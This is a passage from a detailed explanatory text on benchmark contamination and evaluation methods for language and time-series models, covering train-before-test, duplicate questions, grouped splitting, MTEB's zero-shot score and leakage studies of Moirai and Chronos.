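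If a model does well on the development suite but badly on the unseen one, the team has probably fitted its choices too closely to particular benchmarks. The unseen suite doesn't test new tasks, because Tülu 3's training data included plenty of mathematics and programming. It comes closest in instruction following. IFEval, in the development suite, checks whether a response obeys constraints such as a word limit, and its unseen counterpart uses other kinds of constraints.

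The Olmo 3 team used the same approach for its base models, holding out MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard among others. Held-out benchmarks are useful only if they are independent of the development suite. MMLU-Pro reuses many of MMLU's questions, so it is a doubtful choice for a team that develops on MMLU.

Another way to keep a task new is to invent its rules. *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that write down what they have learned from earlier tasks. The benchmark has 24 groups, each with five training tasks and five test tasks set in the same simulated business. The training tasks reveal parts of the company's private rules, and the test tasks combine those rules in new ways. For example, one training task might involve an unusual expiry date for invoices and another a blacklist of suppliers, while a test task might require both.

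The training and test tasks have to be related enough for learning to transfer, but different enough that the agent can't succeed by memorising. Learning from the training tasks raised agents' accuracy by up to 16.4 points. Some of that gain comes from how the tasks were selected, because Zhou and colleagues kept a group of tasks only if training raised a trial agent's score by roughly 10 to 30 points. The benchmark is therefore better suited to comparing ways of learning than to showing that agents learn from experience in general.

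### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accept that developers will prepare models for the tasks in popular benchmarks. They call this training on the test task, distinguish it from training on the test data, and don't consider it malpractice. They are concerned that models have had different amounts of preparation, which makes their scores hard to compare.

They studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers' reports began to mention instruction data and similar preparation in pretraining. The researchers then fitted this formula to the scores on MMLU and on GSM8K:

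accuracy = *r* + *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θ* × *N*

Here *r* is the accuracy expected from guessing, and *C* is the computation used in pretraining, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Accuracy improves at a rate *α* once log *C* exceeds *c*. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead at the same amount of computation. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

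The researchers adjusted for preparation by giving every model the same additional training before testing it. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the remaining differences between them were small and not statistically significant.

The researchers then trained some of the older models on these tasks, and those models outperformed the other older models by about as much as the newer models had. When the researchers trained both groups further, the lead disappeared again. This makes it much more plausible that task training caused the gap between old and new models, though it doesn't prove that every newer model gained its lead that way.

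Changing the question format gave the clearest evidence about MMLU. In the usual format, the prompt lists four answers and the model picks a letter. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead when picking a letter | Newer models' lead in cloze format |
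| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | About 7 points | Not significant |
| ARC-Challenge | Large | Not significant |
| HellaSwag | Large | Not significant |

The newer models led on all three benchmarks only when they had to pick a letter. If they had memorised MMLU's facts or answers, they should have kept some lead in the cloze format. They had apparently become better at multiple-choice questions without knowing much more than older models trained with the same amount of computation.

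The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because practice on 600,000 problems can teach a model arithmetic as well as how to present an answer. Equal scores afterwards show that older models could catch up with training, but not that the newer models' original lead was only a matter of format.

The adjustment changed the rankings too. On GSM8K, models moved by 7.7 places on average, and one moved by 21. Before the adjustment, the Qwen 1.5 family looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia, but afterwards all three followed about the same trend. The adjustment also cut the measured improvement since November 2023 in the best accuracy for a given amount of computation to about a sixth.

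The newer models could still be better in practice. Llama 3 8B, for example, did about as well as Llama 2 70B after a similar amount of pretraining computation, and it takes much less computation to run because it has about a ninth of the parameters. The comparison covers only models available by 2024, so it doesn't show how much later progress came from task training.

### Apparent emergence

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models perform at chance and larger ones suddenly improve, so that nobody could have predicted this from the small models. MMLU scores showed this pattern. In the formula, *c* marks where the improvement begins.

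Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained the older models on multiple-choice questions and tested them repeatedly along the way. Before this training, MMLU scores began to rise at about 10²² operations of pretraining, roughly the amount used for Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 training examples, they began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly the amount used for Pythia 410M and about 17 times fewer than before.

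The scores also became easier to predict. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of pretraining computation explained 63% of the variation before this training and 95% afterwards. Part of the sudden improvement on MMLU therefore probably came from models learning to handle the question format rather than acquiring the knowledge.

Scoring is a competing explanation, since accuracy can jump while a model improves steadily. But it can't fully explain the jump on MMLU, which remained when the researchers used the Brier score, a measure that also takes into account how much probability the model gives to each option. Scoring may still be the whole explanation on other benchmarks.

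### Train-before-test

Later work turned the adjustment into a general way to compare models, called train-before-test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied it to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned each model on each benchmark's training set, producing 1,464 tuned models, and then compared the rankings from different benchmarks.

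They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's *τ*:

*τ* = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The average *τ* between benchmarks rose from 0.52 without the extra training to 0.76 with it. If there are no ties, this means that two benchmarks on average ranked 76% of model pairs in the same order without the extra training and 88% with it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, *τ* rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

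Zhang and colleagues interpret the new rankings as measuring a model's potential, or what it can achieve after adaptation, which is useful to a company choosing a model to fine-tune. However, they excluded six benchmarks on which fine-tuning had produced odd results, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, so the remaining benchmarks were ones where the method worked reasonably well.

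Agreement between benchmarks also doesn't show that the rankings are right. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and if fine-tuning removed their individual strengths, the benchmarks would agree because each would rank the models mostly by size and pretraining. Those strengths may matter to someone who wants to use a model without tuning it, and Zhang and colleagues accept that direct evaluation is still the right way to measure performance in that case.

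Train-before-test might also give developers better incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a 2026 conference paper, treats benchmarks as a game in which each developer decides how to tune its model. It proves that current benchmarks lead to games without a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Under certain assumptions, giving every model the same tuning before the test produces exactly one equilibrium, in which the ranking matches the models' underlying quality. Developers would have little to gain from extra tuning of their own, because every model would get that tuning anyway.

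### A version without a training set

Many benchmarks have no suitable training set, and the choice of a substitute can change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

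Their alternative needs only one solved example and the test questions without their answers:

1. The model practises on the solved example with reinforcement learning, which teaches it the format of the task.
2. It then answers each test question 32 times, and the program treats its most common answer as correct.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the responses that gave this answer.

If 20 of 32 responses to the baker question were 73, the program would reward those 20. It would also reward a wrong answer if that were the most common, so the method works only if the model is already fairly competent. On a test of medical diagnosis, a small model that skipped the first step ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses.

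Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to models that other teams had built by training it further on reasoning. In published results, those models led the base model by an average of 27 points. The lead almost disappeared once all the models had received the same preparation, though versions trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task, while distillation from a strong model can produce more lasting gains.

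The 27-point lead comes from scores in other papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the later scores themselves, so some of the change may be due to different test settings. Memorisation is another possible explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of MATH-500's problems from their openings, so the practice may have helped it retrieve answers it had already memorised. Memorisation can't easily explain the similar pattern that Wang and Heckel found in Llama models, which showed much less sign of memorising the test.

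Every model here is trained on the test questions, which would normally be a serious error, but none is given the official answers except for the one solved example. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on both halves. The scores were almost the same, so the models had learned more than those particular questions.

For one small model on GSM8K, this method took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, compared with about 32 times for conventional train-before-test. The method isn't suitable for writing code, because two correct programs can look completely different and a majority vote would count them as different answers.

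### Unfair advantage or useful preparation

People who regard task practice as an unfair advantage are usually comparing models or training methods. If one developer trains its model on 100,000 multiple-choice questions and another doesn't, the difference in their MMLU scores partly reflects that choice. The second model might catch up after a few hours of tuning, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the first is more knowledgeable or has a more efficient architecture.

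Others reply that developers are supposed to make models good at the tasks people need, such as flattening lists in the case of a coding assistant, and that customers have no reason to care whether another model could have learned them too. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare task practice to the altitude training some runners did before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban it, and athletes came to regard it as a good way to train.

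Both views are reasonable because they concern different claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Is task practice allowed? | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The released model is good at this kind of task | Yes | New items of the kind that users will bring |
| One base model is a better starting point than another | Yes, if every model gets the same amount | Scores after equal task training |
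| A new training method improves reasoning in general | Yes, if the comparison model gets it too | Equal task training, and tests of other kinds of reasoning |
| The model can do this kind of task without having trained on it | No | A held-out task, and a search of all training data for that task and close relatives |

A model trained on multiple-choice questions until it scores 80% on new ones has learned to answer such questions. But a developer that presents the score as evidence of knowledge should also report a result in another format, because many users will ask questions without listing four possible answers.

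Outsiders can rarely test the last three claims for commercial models. Train-before-test requires access to a model's weights or a service for fine-tuning it, and showing that a task was new to a model requires access to its training data. Outsiders who can only send questions and read the answers can test how well the released model does a task, but not how much training on that kind of task it needed.

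## Duplicates within and between benchmarks

Test items can duplicate one another as well as the training data. If a benchmark repeats questions, its score is less precise than it would be with the same number of distinct questions. If two benchmarks share questions, an average that includes both gives some skills extra weight. A dataset that developers use for tuning may also contain a benchmark's test questions, and this can leak the answers.

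### Repeated questions within one benchmark

Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicates in seven benchmarks. All seven also contained questions whose text gives away the answer to another question, sometimes because the builders had made several items from one document. In one HellaSwag item, the correct ending is that more clips show a person riding a board pulled by a kite. Another item opens with the same scene, including that ending, and the model must choose what happens next.

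The researchers compared the questions' text, including the correct answers, and removed one question at random from each matching pair. They filtered each dataset on its own and then all seven together.

| Dataset | Questions | Removed within the dataset | Removed across datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1,416 | 3 |
| PIQA | 16,113 | 7,386 | 6 |
| SIQA | 33,410 | 29,756 | 10 |
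| BoolQ | 3,269 | 409 | 2 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 4,423 | 15 |
| WinoGrande | 40,398 | 21,944 | 0 |
| ARC-Easy | 5,197 | 2,568 | 13 |

These counts include many questions that only looked alike, because Bordt and colleagues set the filter strictly enough, especially in SIQA, to catch every real pair. The PIQA, SIQA and WinoGrande figures come from training splits, not test splits. One of the few matches across datasets paired an ARC-Easy question about what waves transfer to a toy boat with an MMLU question about what a wave transfers. The answer to both is "energy".

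Language models also repeat one another when they write test questions. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), several models wrote 420 questions for a test in which models assess each other. Eleven questions each appeared word for word in the output of two to six models, which made 22 of the 420 redundant. In each of another 36 groups, the questions paraphrased the same task and had the same answer. About 38% of the reasoning questions were redundant, compared with 2% of the creative ones.

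### Questions shared between benchmarks

*Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) defines benchmark overlap as the degree to which two tests measure the same capabilities. Two tests can overlap in this sense without sharing a question, but shared questions are easier to verify. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) combined 54 benchmarks into one collection and searched it for them. Among the English benchmarks it found 285 pairs with an embedding similarity of at least 0.9, and nearly all were exact copies. Most came from three pairs of benchmarks:

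| Benchmarks | Shared questions | Questions in the collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU and SeaEval, a multilingual and cultural test | About 100 | 14,042 and 275 |
| GSM8K and ToolQA, a test of using external tools | About 100 | 1,319 and 1,545 |
| MATH and MMLU | About 80 | 4,521 and 14,042 |

The same overlap can be negligible for one benchmark and serious for the other. MMLU and SeaEval share a hundred questions, which make up less than 1% of MMLU but more than a third of the SeaEval questions in the collection. These questions are about American civics and general knowledge, so a model's score for knowledge of American culture partly repeats its MMLU score.

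Benchmark builders also create overlap on purpose when they shorten a benchmark, as with MATH-500, or extend one, as with MMLU-Pro. SQuAD 2.0 keeps questions from the original SQuAD and adds others whose answers aren't in the passages. QNLI turns SQuAD's questions and passages into a classification task.

Shared questions leak test data when a developer tunes a model on one benchmark and tests it on the other. The 1,319 GSM8K problems in the collection are the GSM8K test split. A developer who excluded GSM8K by name but tuned a model on ToolQA would therefore train it on about 100 GSM8K test problems.

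Split names can also mislead developers. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, has a reading version, which supplies documents, and an open-domain version, which doesn't. The usual open-domain test set is the reading version's development split, so anyone who tunes a model on the reading version's training and development splits has trained it on the whole open-domain test set.

### Open-domain question answering in 2020

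A test set can also overlap with its own training set. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) examined TriviaQA, WebQuestions and the open-domain version of Natural Questions, whose builders had all split their question-answer pairs at random. No question occurred twice in exactly the same words, but random splitting had put many questions in the training set and their paraphrases in the test set.

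For 1,000 test questions from each dataset, annotators read up to 50 training questions with similar answers and marked any that asked the same thing.

| Dataset | Test questions with a paraphrase in training data | Test answers also in training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 71.7% |
| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 57.9% |

In a sample of 100 matched pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two. For example, one question asks who played Pink in "Pink Floyd The Wall" and the other asks who played Pink in the movie "The Wall". Only five pairs required a deeper understanding of the language.

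Lewis and colleagues then scored several models separately on repeated and new questions. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions. The first three systems look up Wikipedia passages before answering, while T5-11B and BART answer from memory. The last system is a simple program that finds the most similar training question and copies its answer.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, answer in training data | New question and new answer |
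| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying program | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

Repeated questions made up about a third of the test but accounted for roughly five-sixths of BART's correct answers (0.325 × 67.6 = 22.0 of its 26.5 points) and a little under half of Fusion-in-Decoder's. Copying answers from the training questions beat BART, a result Lewis and colleagues stress, but only by 0.2 points here and 2.2 on TriviaQA, and BART was a point ahead on WebQuestions. Still, a model that does no better than copying has learned little beyond its training questions.

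The gap between repeated and new questions overstates the effect of repetition. Common answers, such as countries and famous people, are more likely to occur in the training data, so questions with new answers tend to be about more obscure things and are harder for that reason too. The study didn't test a model that had never seen the training split, which would have shown how much harder these questions are.

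All these systems are obsolete, and developers now usually test language models without first tuning them on a benchmark's training split. But those splits are on the web, so they can still end up in pretraining data. A filter that searches a pretraining corpus only for the test questions could miss paraphrases of them in the training split, and about a third of TriviaQA's test questions have such a paraphrase. Removing all of a benchmark's splits, as the Olmo 3 team did, avoids this.

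### How repeated items affect the margin of error

Even if nothing has leaked, related items make a score less certain. If a benchmark asks five questions about one passage, a model that misunderstands the passage may get all five wrong, so the five answers provide less information than answers about five separate passages would.

Suppose a test has *n* items in equal groups of *m*. Let *σ*² be the variance of the score on one item, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the scores of two items in the same group. The variance of a group's total score is then

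*mσ*² + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρσ*² = *mσ*² × (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

There are *n*/*m* groups. Adding their variances and dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average score:

(*σ*² / *n*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

For independent items it would be *σ*² / *n*. The test is therefore as precise as one with this many independent items:

effective number of items = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Take a reading test of 1,000 questions, five per passage, on which a model scores 60%.

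| Correlation *ρ* | Effective number of items | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (unrelated questions) | 1,000 | 1.5 points |
| 0.2 | 556 | 2.1 points |
| 0.5 | 333 | 2.7 points |
| 1 (exact copies) | 200 | 3.5 points |

If the correlation is 0.5, the 95% margin of error grows from about 3 points to about 5. When comparing two models on the same test, the relevant correlation is between the differences in their scores on each item, and this correlation may be lower.

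Keeping exact copies makes the average score less precise than removing them, unless all the groups of copies are the same size, counting a question without copies as a group of one. If a model always answers copies alike and the groups have sizes *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on, the effective number of items is *n*² / (*m*₁² + *m*₂² + …). In *Agents-as-Peers*, 387 of the 420 questions had no exact copy and the other 33 formed 11 groups. Even if every group had three members, the effective number would be 420² / (387 + 11 × 9), or about 363. Deleting the 22 surplus copies leaves 398 questions and a more precise average, because the repeated questions no longer count more than once.

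Real groups vary in size, and nobody knows *ρ* in advance. Clustered standard errors, which Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies to language-model tests, estimate the uncertainty from the results themselves:

standard error = (1/*n*) × √(Σ over groups of (sum of the group's deviations from the average score)²)

If a model gets all of a group's items right or all of them wrong, the deviations add up before their sum is squared, which makes the standard error larger. If the results within a group are unrelated, the deviations partly cancel.

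The same method works when a model answers each question several times. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that clustered standard errors can then be more than three times as large as the usual ones. A factor of three means the effective sample size is a ninth of the number of answers. But the method needs many groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested it on small simulated benchmarks and found its error bars unreliable.

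### Averages over overlapping benchmarks

Developers and leaderboards often average a model's scores over several benchmarks. If three of these mainly test arithmetic, arithmetic counts three times. A model that is better at arithmetic could then rank above one that would have the higher average if each skill had one test.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 90 | 80 |
| Law | 60 | 70 |
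| Translation | 60 | 70 |
| Average with one test per skill | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| Average with three arithmetic tests | 78.0 | 76.0 |

Real models have different strengths too. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* compared 15 open models by subject and found that 29.5% of the pairs ranked in a different order on science than on art and sports. The choice of benchmarks can therefore decide which of two similar models comes out ahead. Leaked questions also do more damage when they appear in several benchmarks, because they raise several scores at once.

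Removing copied questions doesn't fully solve this problem, since three arithmetic tests with no questions in common would give arithmetic as much weight as three that overlap. An evaluator can instead average the scores within each skill, then average across skills. *MMTEB* (2025), a multilingual benchmark for embedding models, uses the correlations between tasks to choose a varied set. A high correlation alone doesn't prove that two tests measure the same skill, because strong models tend to do well on most tests.

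### Splitting by cluster

The remedy for paraphrases on both sides of a split is to keep related items together, a method called grouped splitting. It works as follows:

1. Pool all the tests and tuning sets, including every split, and record each item's source, such as a passage, web page, code repository or older dataset.
2. Link items that come from the same source.
3. Link items with similar content, using MinHash for shared wording and embeddings for paraphrases.
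4. Treat all items connected by a chain of links as one cluster.
5. Assign each whole cluster to either the training or the test side. If a published test has to stay intact, delete the related training items instead.
6. Report how many items each dataset lost, and which similarity thresholds and definition of a source produced the clusters.

Suppose a test contains the original baker question, one tuning set contains its near-duplicate, and another tuning set contains the orchard problem. The text search links the two baker questions, and the embedding search links the orchard problem to one of them. This puts all three in one cluster, so the developer deletes the two tuning items. The train-timetable problem isn't linked to any of them, so it stays in the training data.

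Deciding what counts as a source takes some judgment. Treating all of Wikipedia as one source puts most reading tests in a single enormous cluster, while treating each paragraph as its own source can put questions about the same article on opposite sides of a split. Chains of linked items can also grow so long that the first and last have little in common. Developers should read some of the largest clusters before deleting anything.

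A synthetic example in *BAITBENCH* by Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) shows why the source matters. Each sample belongs to an entity, such as a user or device, and its target value includes an offset specific to that entity that the sample's other features can't predict. If samples from one entity are in both the training and test sets, a program can estimate the offset by averaging that entity's target values in the training set, but it can't do this for new entities. Likewise, a model that has trained on four questions about a passage has an advantage on the fifth that it won't have on a new passage.

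Scores usually fall after grouped splitting. The lower score is a better guide to performance if users will bring new documents and problems. Search engine users often ask questions that others have asked before, so the score on repeated questions also matters for a search engine.

### Comparing tasks for terminal agents

Tasks for AI agents are harder to compare than quiz questions, because each consists of instructions, files, tools and hidden checks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* compared the instructions of its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test instances from 12 groups of benchmarks. The researchers searched for overlap in three steps:

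1. They looked for shared runs of 13 or 14 tokens and found none.
2. For each group of benchmarks, they shortlisted the pairs with the most similar wording by three measures, one of which preserved mathematical notation.
3. A language model, GPT-5.6-luna, read both descriptions in each of the 190 shortlisted pairs and judged whether one task was a copy or close paraphrase of the other.

The judge found no contaminated or uncertain pairs, so the researchers kept all the training tasks. The highest Jaccard similarity between any two descriptions, measured on runs of five tokens, was 0.006, which is strong evidence that nobody had copied the test instructions. The evidence against thorough paraphrases is weaker, because the judge checked only 190 of about five million possible pairs and all three shortlisting measures depend on shared words. The comparison would also miss two tasks with the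 same files and solution but different instructions.

The figure of 3,251 instances overstates the breadth of the search. About two-thirds are mathematics problems or cipher puzzles, which were unlikely to match tasks such as repairing a server. The total also counts Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 separately, but they have 89 tasks each and almost identical similarity figures, so most of the tasks are probably the same.

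Some training tasks are closely related because the researchers' system writes harder versions of tasks it has already accepted. It developed one task, about restoring a photo library, into two branches of three successive versions each. Anyone who sets aside some of the training tasks for validation should keep all versions of a task in the same split, even if their instructions differ enough that a text search for duplicates would miss them.

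### MTEB's label for unseen tasks

The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) tests embedding models on tasks such as search, clustering and classification. Many of its datasets have training splits, and developers often tune models on them. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, describe a score that shows how much of the benchmark a model's developers left out of training:

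*z* = 1 − (benchmark datasets the model trained on / all benchmark datasets)

A model that trained on 2 of a benchmark's 40 datasets would have a zero-shot score of 95%. e5-mistral-7b-instruct has the same zero-shot score on the second English version of MTEB, where it performs well across tasks. On the older English version, the highest-ranking models had trained on benchmark tasks.

MTEB's maintainers at first showed only models with a zero-shot score of 100% or undisclosed training data on the leaderboard. Users objected that this penalised honesty, since developers could keep a model listed by not disclosing its training data. The maintainers then replaced the strict filter with a more detailed display.

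The code on MTEB's *Models* documentation page gives no score to a model with undisclosed training data. For other models, it counts the datasets the developer listed, similar datasets, and any listed for the model the developer started from. But if that earlier model's training data is undisclosed, the code ignores that model and still calculates a score, which can be as high as 100%.

The score measures exposure to tasks rather than leaked test items. Training on a dataset's training split lowers the score even if that split contains no test items, while an accidental copy of a test in the pretraining data doesn't affect it. The score also doesn't measure how much a model gained from the datasets it trained on.

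*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) altered the texts in MTEB's tests and measured how far scores fell. On the English datasets, scores fell by an average of 0.49 points less when a model was known to have trained on the dataset than when MTEB's records showed no such training. If the trained models had depended on the exact test wording, their scores should have fallen more. Training on the dataset may still have given them an advantage, because a model that has learned a task from its training split may keep that advantage when the test texts change.

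## Time series, tables and images

Most of the searches described so far look for shared words, but many kinds of data contain no words. If a gauge collects 12.7 millimetres of rain, one archive may store the value as 127 (tenths of a millimetre) and another as 50 (hundredths of an inch). Four days of readings from that gauge could then appear as 127, 0, 0, 38 in a test and as 50, 0, 0, 15 in the training data, and an n-gram search would find no match.

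Researchers who work with numerical data tend to reuse whole datasets, so one overlooked file can leak an entire test set. Two records can also contain much of the same information even if neither is a copy of the other. For example, two gauges 40 kilometres apart record many of the same storms.

### Direct and indirect leakage in forecasting

A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as hourly electricity use. Forecasters traditionally fitted a model to the earlier part of a series and tested it on the later part. Time series foundation models, such as Chronos, TimesFM, Moirai and Lag-Llama, instead train on a large collection of series and then forecast new ones without further training.

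*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. Leakage is direct when the training data included the test series itself, and indirect when it included related series from the same period. For example, training a model on German share prices up to the end of 2020 exposes it to that spring's crash, which may help it forecast American prices for the same weeks. Splitting the American series by date doesn't prevent this, because the German series continues past the split.

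To see how common direct leakage might be, Meyer and colleagues traced the datasets behind 22 published models. Of the 401 datasets they counted, only 6% had never been in any model's pretraining or fine-tuning data. For example, Lag-Llama was pretrained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that was used as an unseen test for Chronos and TimesFM. Comparing the three models on this dataset gives Lag-Llama an advantage.

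Dataset names are a poor guide to overlap. One collection of electricity readings appears as "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014", "Electricity" and "ECL". Another dataset, "Elecdemand", is part of the Australian data with its values divided by 1,000. Datasets that look the same can also differ. Two repositories each have a ride-sharing dataset from 2015 and cite the same source, but one contains Uber trips and the other Lyft trips. Developers therefore have to compare the actual values, allowing for changes of scale and for hourly readings averaged into daily ones.

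Some published comparisons contain direct leakage. One benchmark accidentally included three datasets that TimesFM and two other models had trained on. Meyer and colleagues report that these models' errors on the three datasets were 47–184% lower than those of the best models without leakage. An error can't fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean that the other models' errors were 47–184% higher. On datasets without leakage, the best foundation model led by only 0.3–14%. This difference suggests that leakage helped, but some datasets may also suit foundation models better than others.

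### Retraining Moirai without the leaked data

Retraining a model without the leaked datasets gives a better estimate. Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) built *GIFT-Eval*, a forecasting benchmark of 23 datasets, and a separate pretraining corpus that excludes them. They trained three sizes of Moirai on this corpus and compared them with the original models, whose training data had included some of the benchmark's datasets.

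Some of the largest differences were on traffic data that sensors in Seattle recorded every five minutes. The table gives each model's error as a multiple of the error of a forecast that simply repeats the previous season's values.

| Moirai version | Short forecasts | Medium | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, original | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Small, retrained | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Base, original | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
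| Base, retrained | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Large, original | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Large, retrained | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The leaked data barely helped the small model but more than halved the large one's error on medium forecasts. But the two versions did about equally well on restaurant visits and daily sales, and the original model did worse at all three sizes on the daily version of M_DENSE, another traffic dataset.

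Meyer and colleagues averaged part of these results and found that leakage lowered the error by 8 points on short forecasts, 15 on medium and 29 on long ones. Those averages are unreliable. The published results for medium and long forecasts of hourly Seattle traffic are identical to those for short and medium forecasts of hourly M_DENSE, almost certainly because of a copying error. The retrained large model also had an error of 1.69 on long M_DENSE forecasts, against 0.61 for the smaller base model, so something other than the missing data may have gone wrong in that run.

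The five-minute Seattle results don't have these problems, and they are good evidence that training on a dataset can greatly improve forecasts for it. They don't show how much of the gain came from memorizing the test values, because the original model may also have learned how traffic on those roads usually behaves.

### Related series from the same period

Meyer and colleagues illustrate indirect leakage with an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport data from Madrid. Two models were trained on bus, road and train figures and then forecast metro ridership, which was in neither training set. One model's training data stopped before the test period, while the other's continued through it. The second model's average error was 43% lower (248 against 439).

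Nearly all the training series in that experiment were closely related to the test data. Meyer and colleagues tested whether the effect would persist in a more varied corpus by training two versions of a small transformer on 484 series, only seven of which were stock indices. One version had index data up to December 2019 and the other up to December 2020. Both forecast the S&P 500 through the 2020 crash.

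Up to 1 May 2020, the version with overlapping data had an average error of 190, about 12% lower than the other version's 217. It had the lower error in eight of ten runs with different random seeds. For the rest of the year, the two versions' average errors were almost identical.

The result suggests leakage, but leakage may not account for all of the 12%. The first version's index data began in 2015, so it included no crash of this kind. The second version may have learned what crashes look like in general rather than what happened in March 2020. Adding data from the 2008 crash to the first version's training data would have tested this. The researchers also tuned the two versions separately, and for the second they used index data from late 2020, which falls within the test period.

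### The rain-gauge study

Neither experiment on related series tested a released foundation model. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) tested one, Chronos. Chronos's public training data includes daily rainfall from one group of American weather stations but not from other stations in the same national network, so the researchers could compare gauges in the training data with similar gauges outside it.

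The researchers cut the records into 576-day windows, and the model forecasts the last 64 days of each from the first 512. After converting the units, they compared the windows with the training files value by value. Of 300 windows from the first group of stations, 299 matched exactly on every day, and they dropped the other one. For comparison, they took 300 windows from the other stations for the same years, 2010 to 2014. Half of those stations were within 39 kilometres of a gauge in the training data.

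Chronos converts measurements into tokens and predicts them much as a language model predicts words, so the researchers measured its total loss over the 64 forecast days. They avoided two common measures of forecast error because about 73% of the days were dry and Chronos's median forecast was usually zero. On one of those measures, every model size scored almost the same as a program that always predicts no rain.

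Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges it had trained on. For the version with 46 million parameters, the average loss was 139.7 on windows from those gauges and 134.7 on windows from the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −5.7 to 16.1. The largest advantage from training consistent with this interval is 5.7, or 4.2% of the loss on the other gauges.

The two groups of windows were not equally hard, however. The researchers measured difficulty without using a model:

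difficulty = average rainfall over the forecast days / average day-to-day change over the previous 512 days

The gauges in the training data had the higher average. Adjusting for this moved the lower end of the interval to −6.5 and the bound to 4.8%. Across four Chronos models with 20 to 709 million parameters, the bound was 4.8–5.2%, or 5.2–5.7% when the researchers grouped nearby gauges because they record the same storms. Under three other definitions of difficulty, the bound fell to between 0.8% and 3.3%.

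A gap of 4.8% would mean that Chronos assigned about 10% more probability, on average, to each day's actual rainfall for a gauge it had trained on. As a second check, the researchers ran five models from other families whose listed training data does not include these gauges. Those models also did worse on the first group, so its gauges are probably harder to forecast. Using these models as the comparison gave a bound of 5.8%.

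The researchers calculate that they would have reliably detected a true advantage only if it was 11.5% or more. The bound is below that because the measured difference was in the opposite direction. The bound depends on the difficulty adjustment being adequate, and it covers one model family and one kind of measurement.

### Why newer data was a poor comparison

Rainfall recorded after Chronos's release would have been the obvious control, because the model can't have seen it. Yang and colleagues collected 1,055 windows of this newer rainfall, starting in June 2024, but found them unsuitable. A simple statistic of the raw data could distinguish the old windows from the new ones slightly better than the researchers' preset limit allowed. The new windows were also easier to forecast. The 46-million-parameter model's loss was 10.2 lower on them than on older windows from the same stations, about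 twice the difference the study was trying to interpret, so comparing old and new rainfall would mostly have measured how the weather had changed.

Meyer and colleagues nevertheless recommend testing models only on data recorded after the latest training cutoff of any model in the comparison. The two positions are compatible because, if every model forecasts the same new data, the difficulty of that data affects them all and the ranking can still be fair. Difficulty becomes a problem when someone compares one model's scores on old and new data to estimate how much leakage helped.

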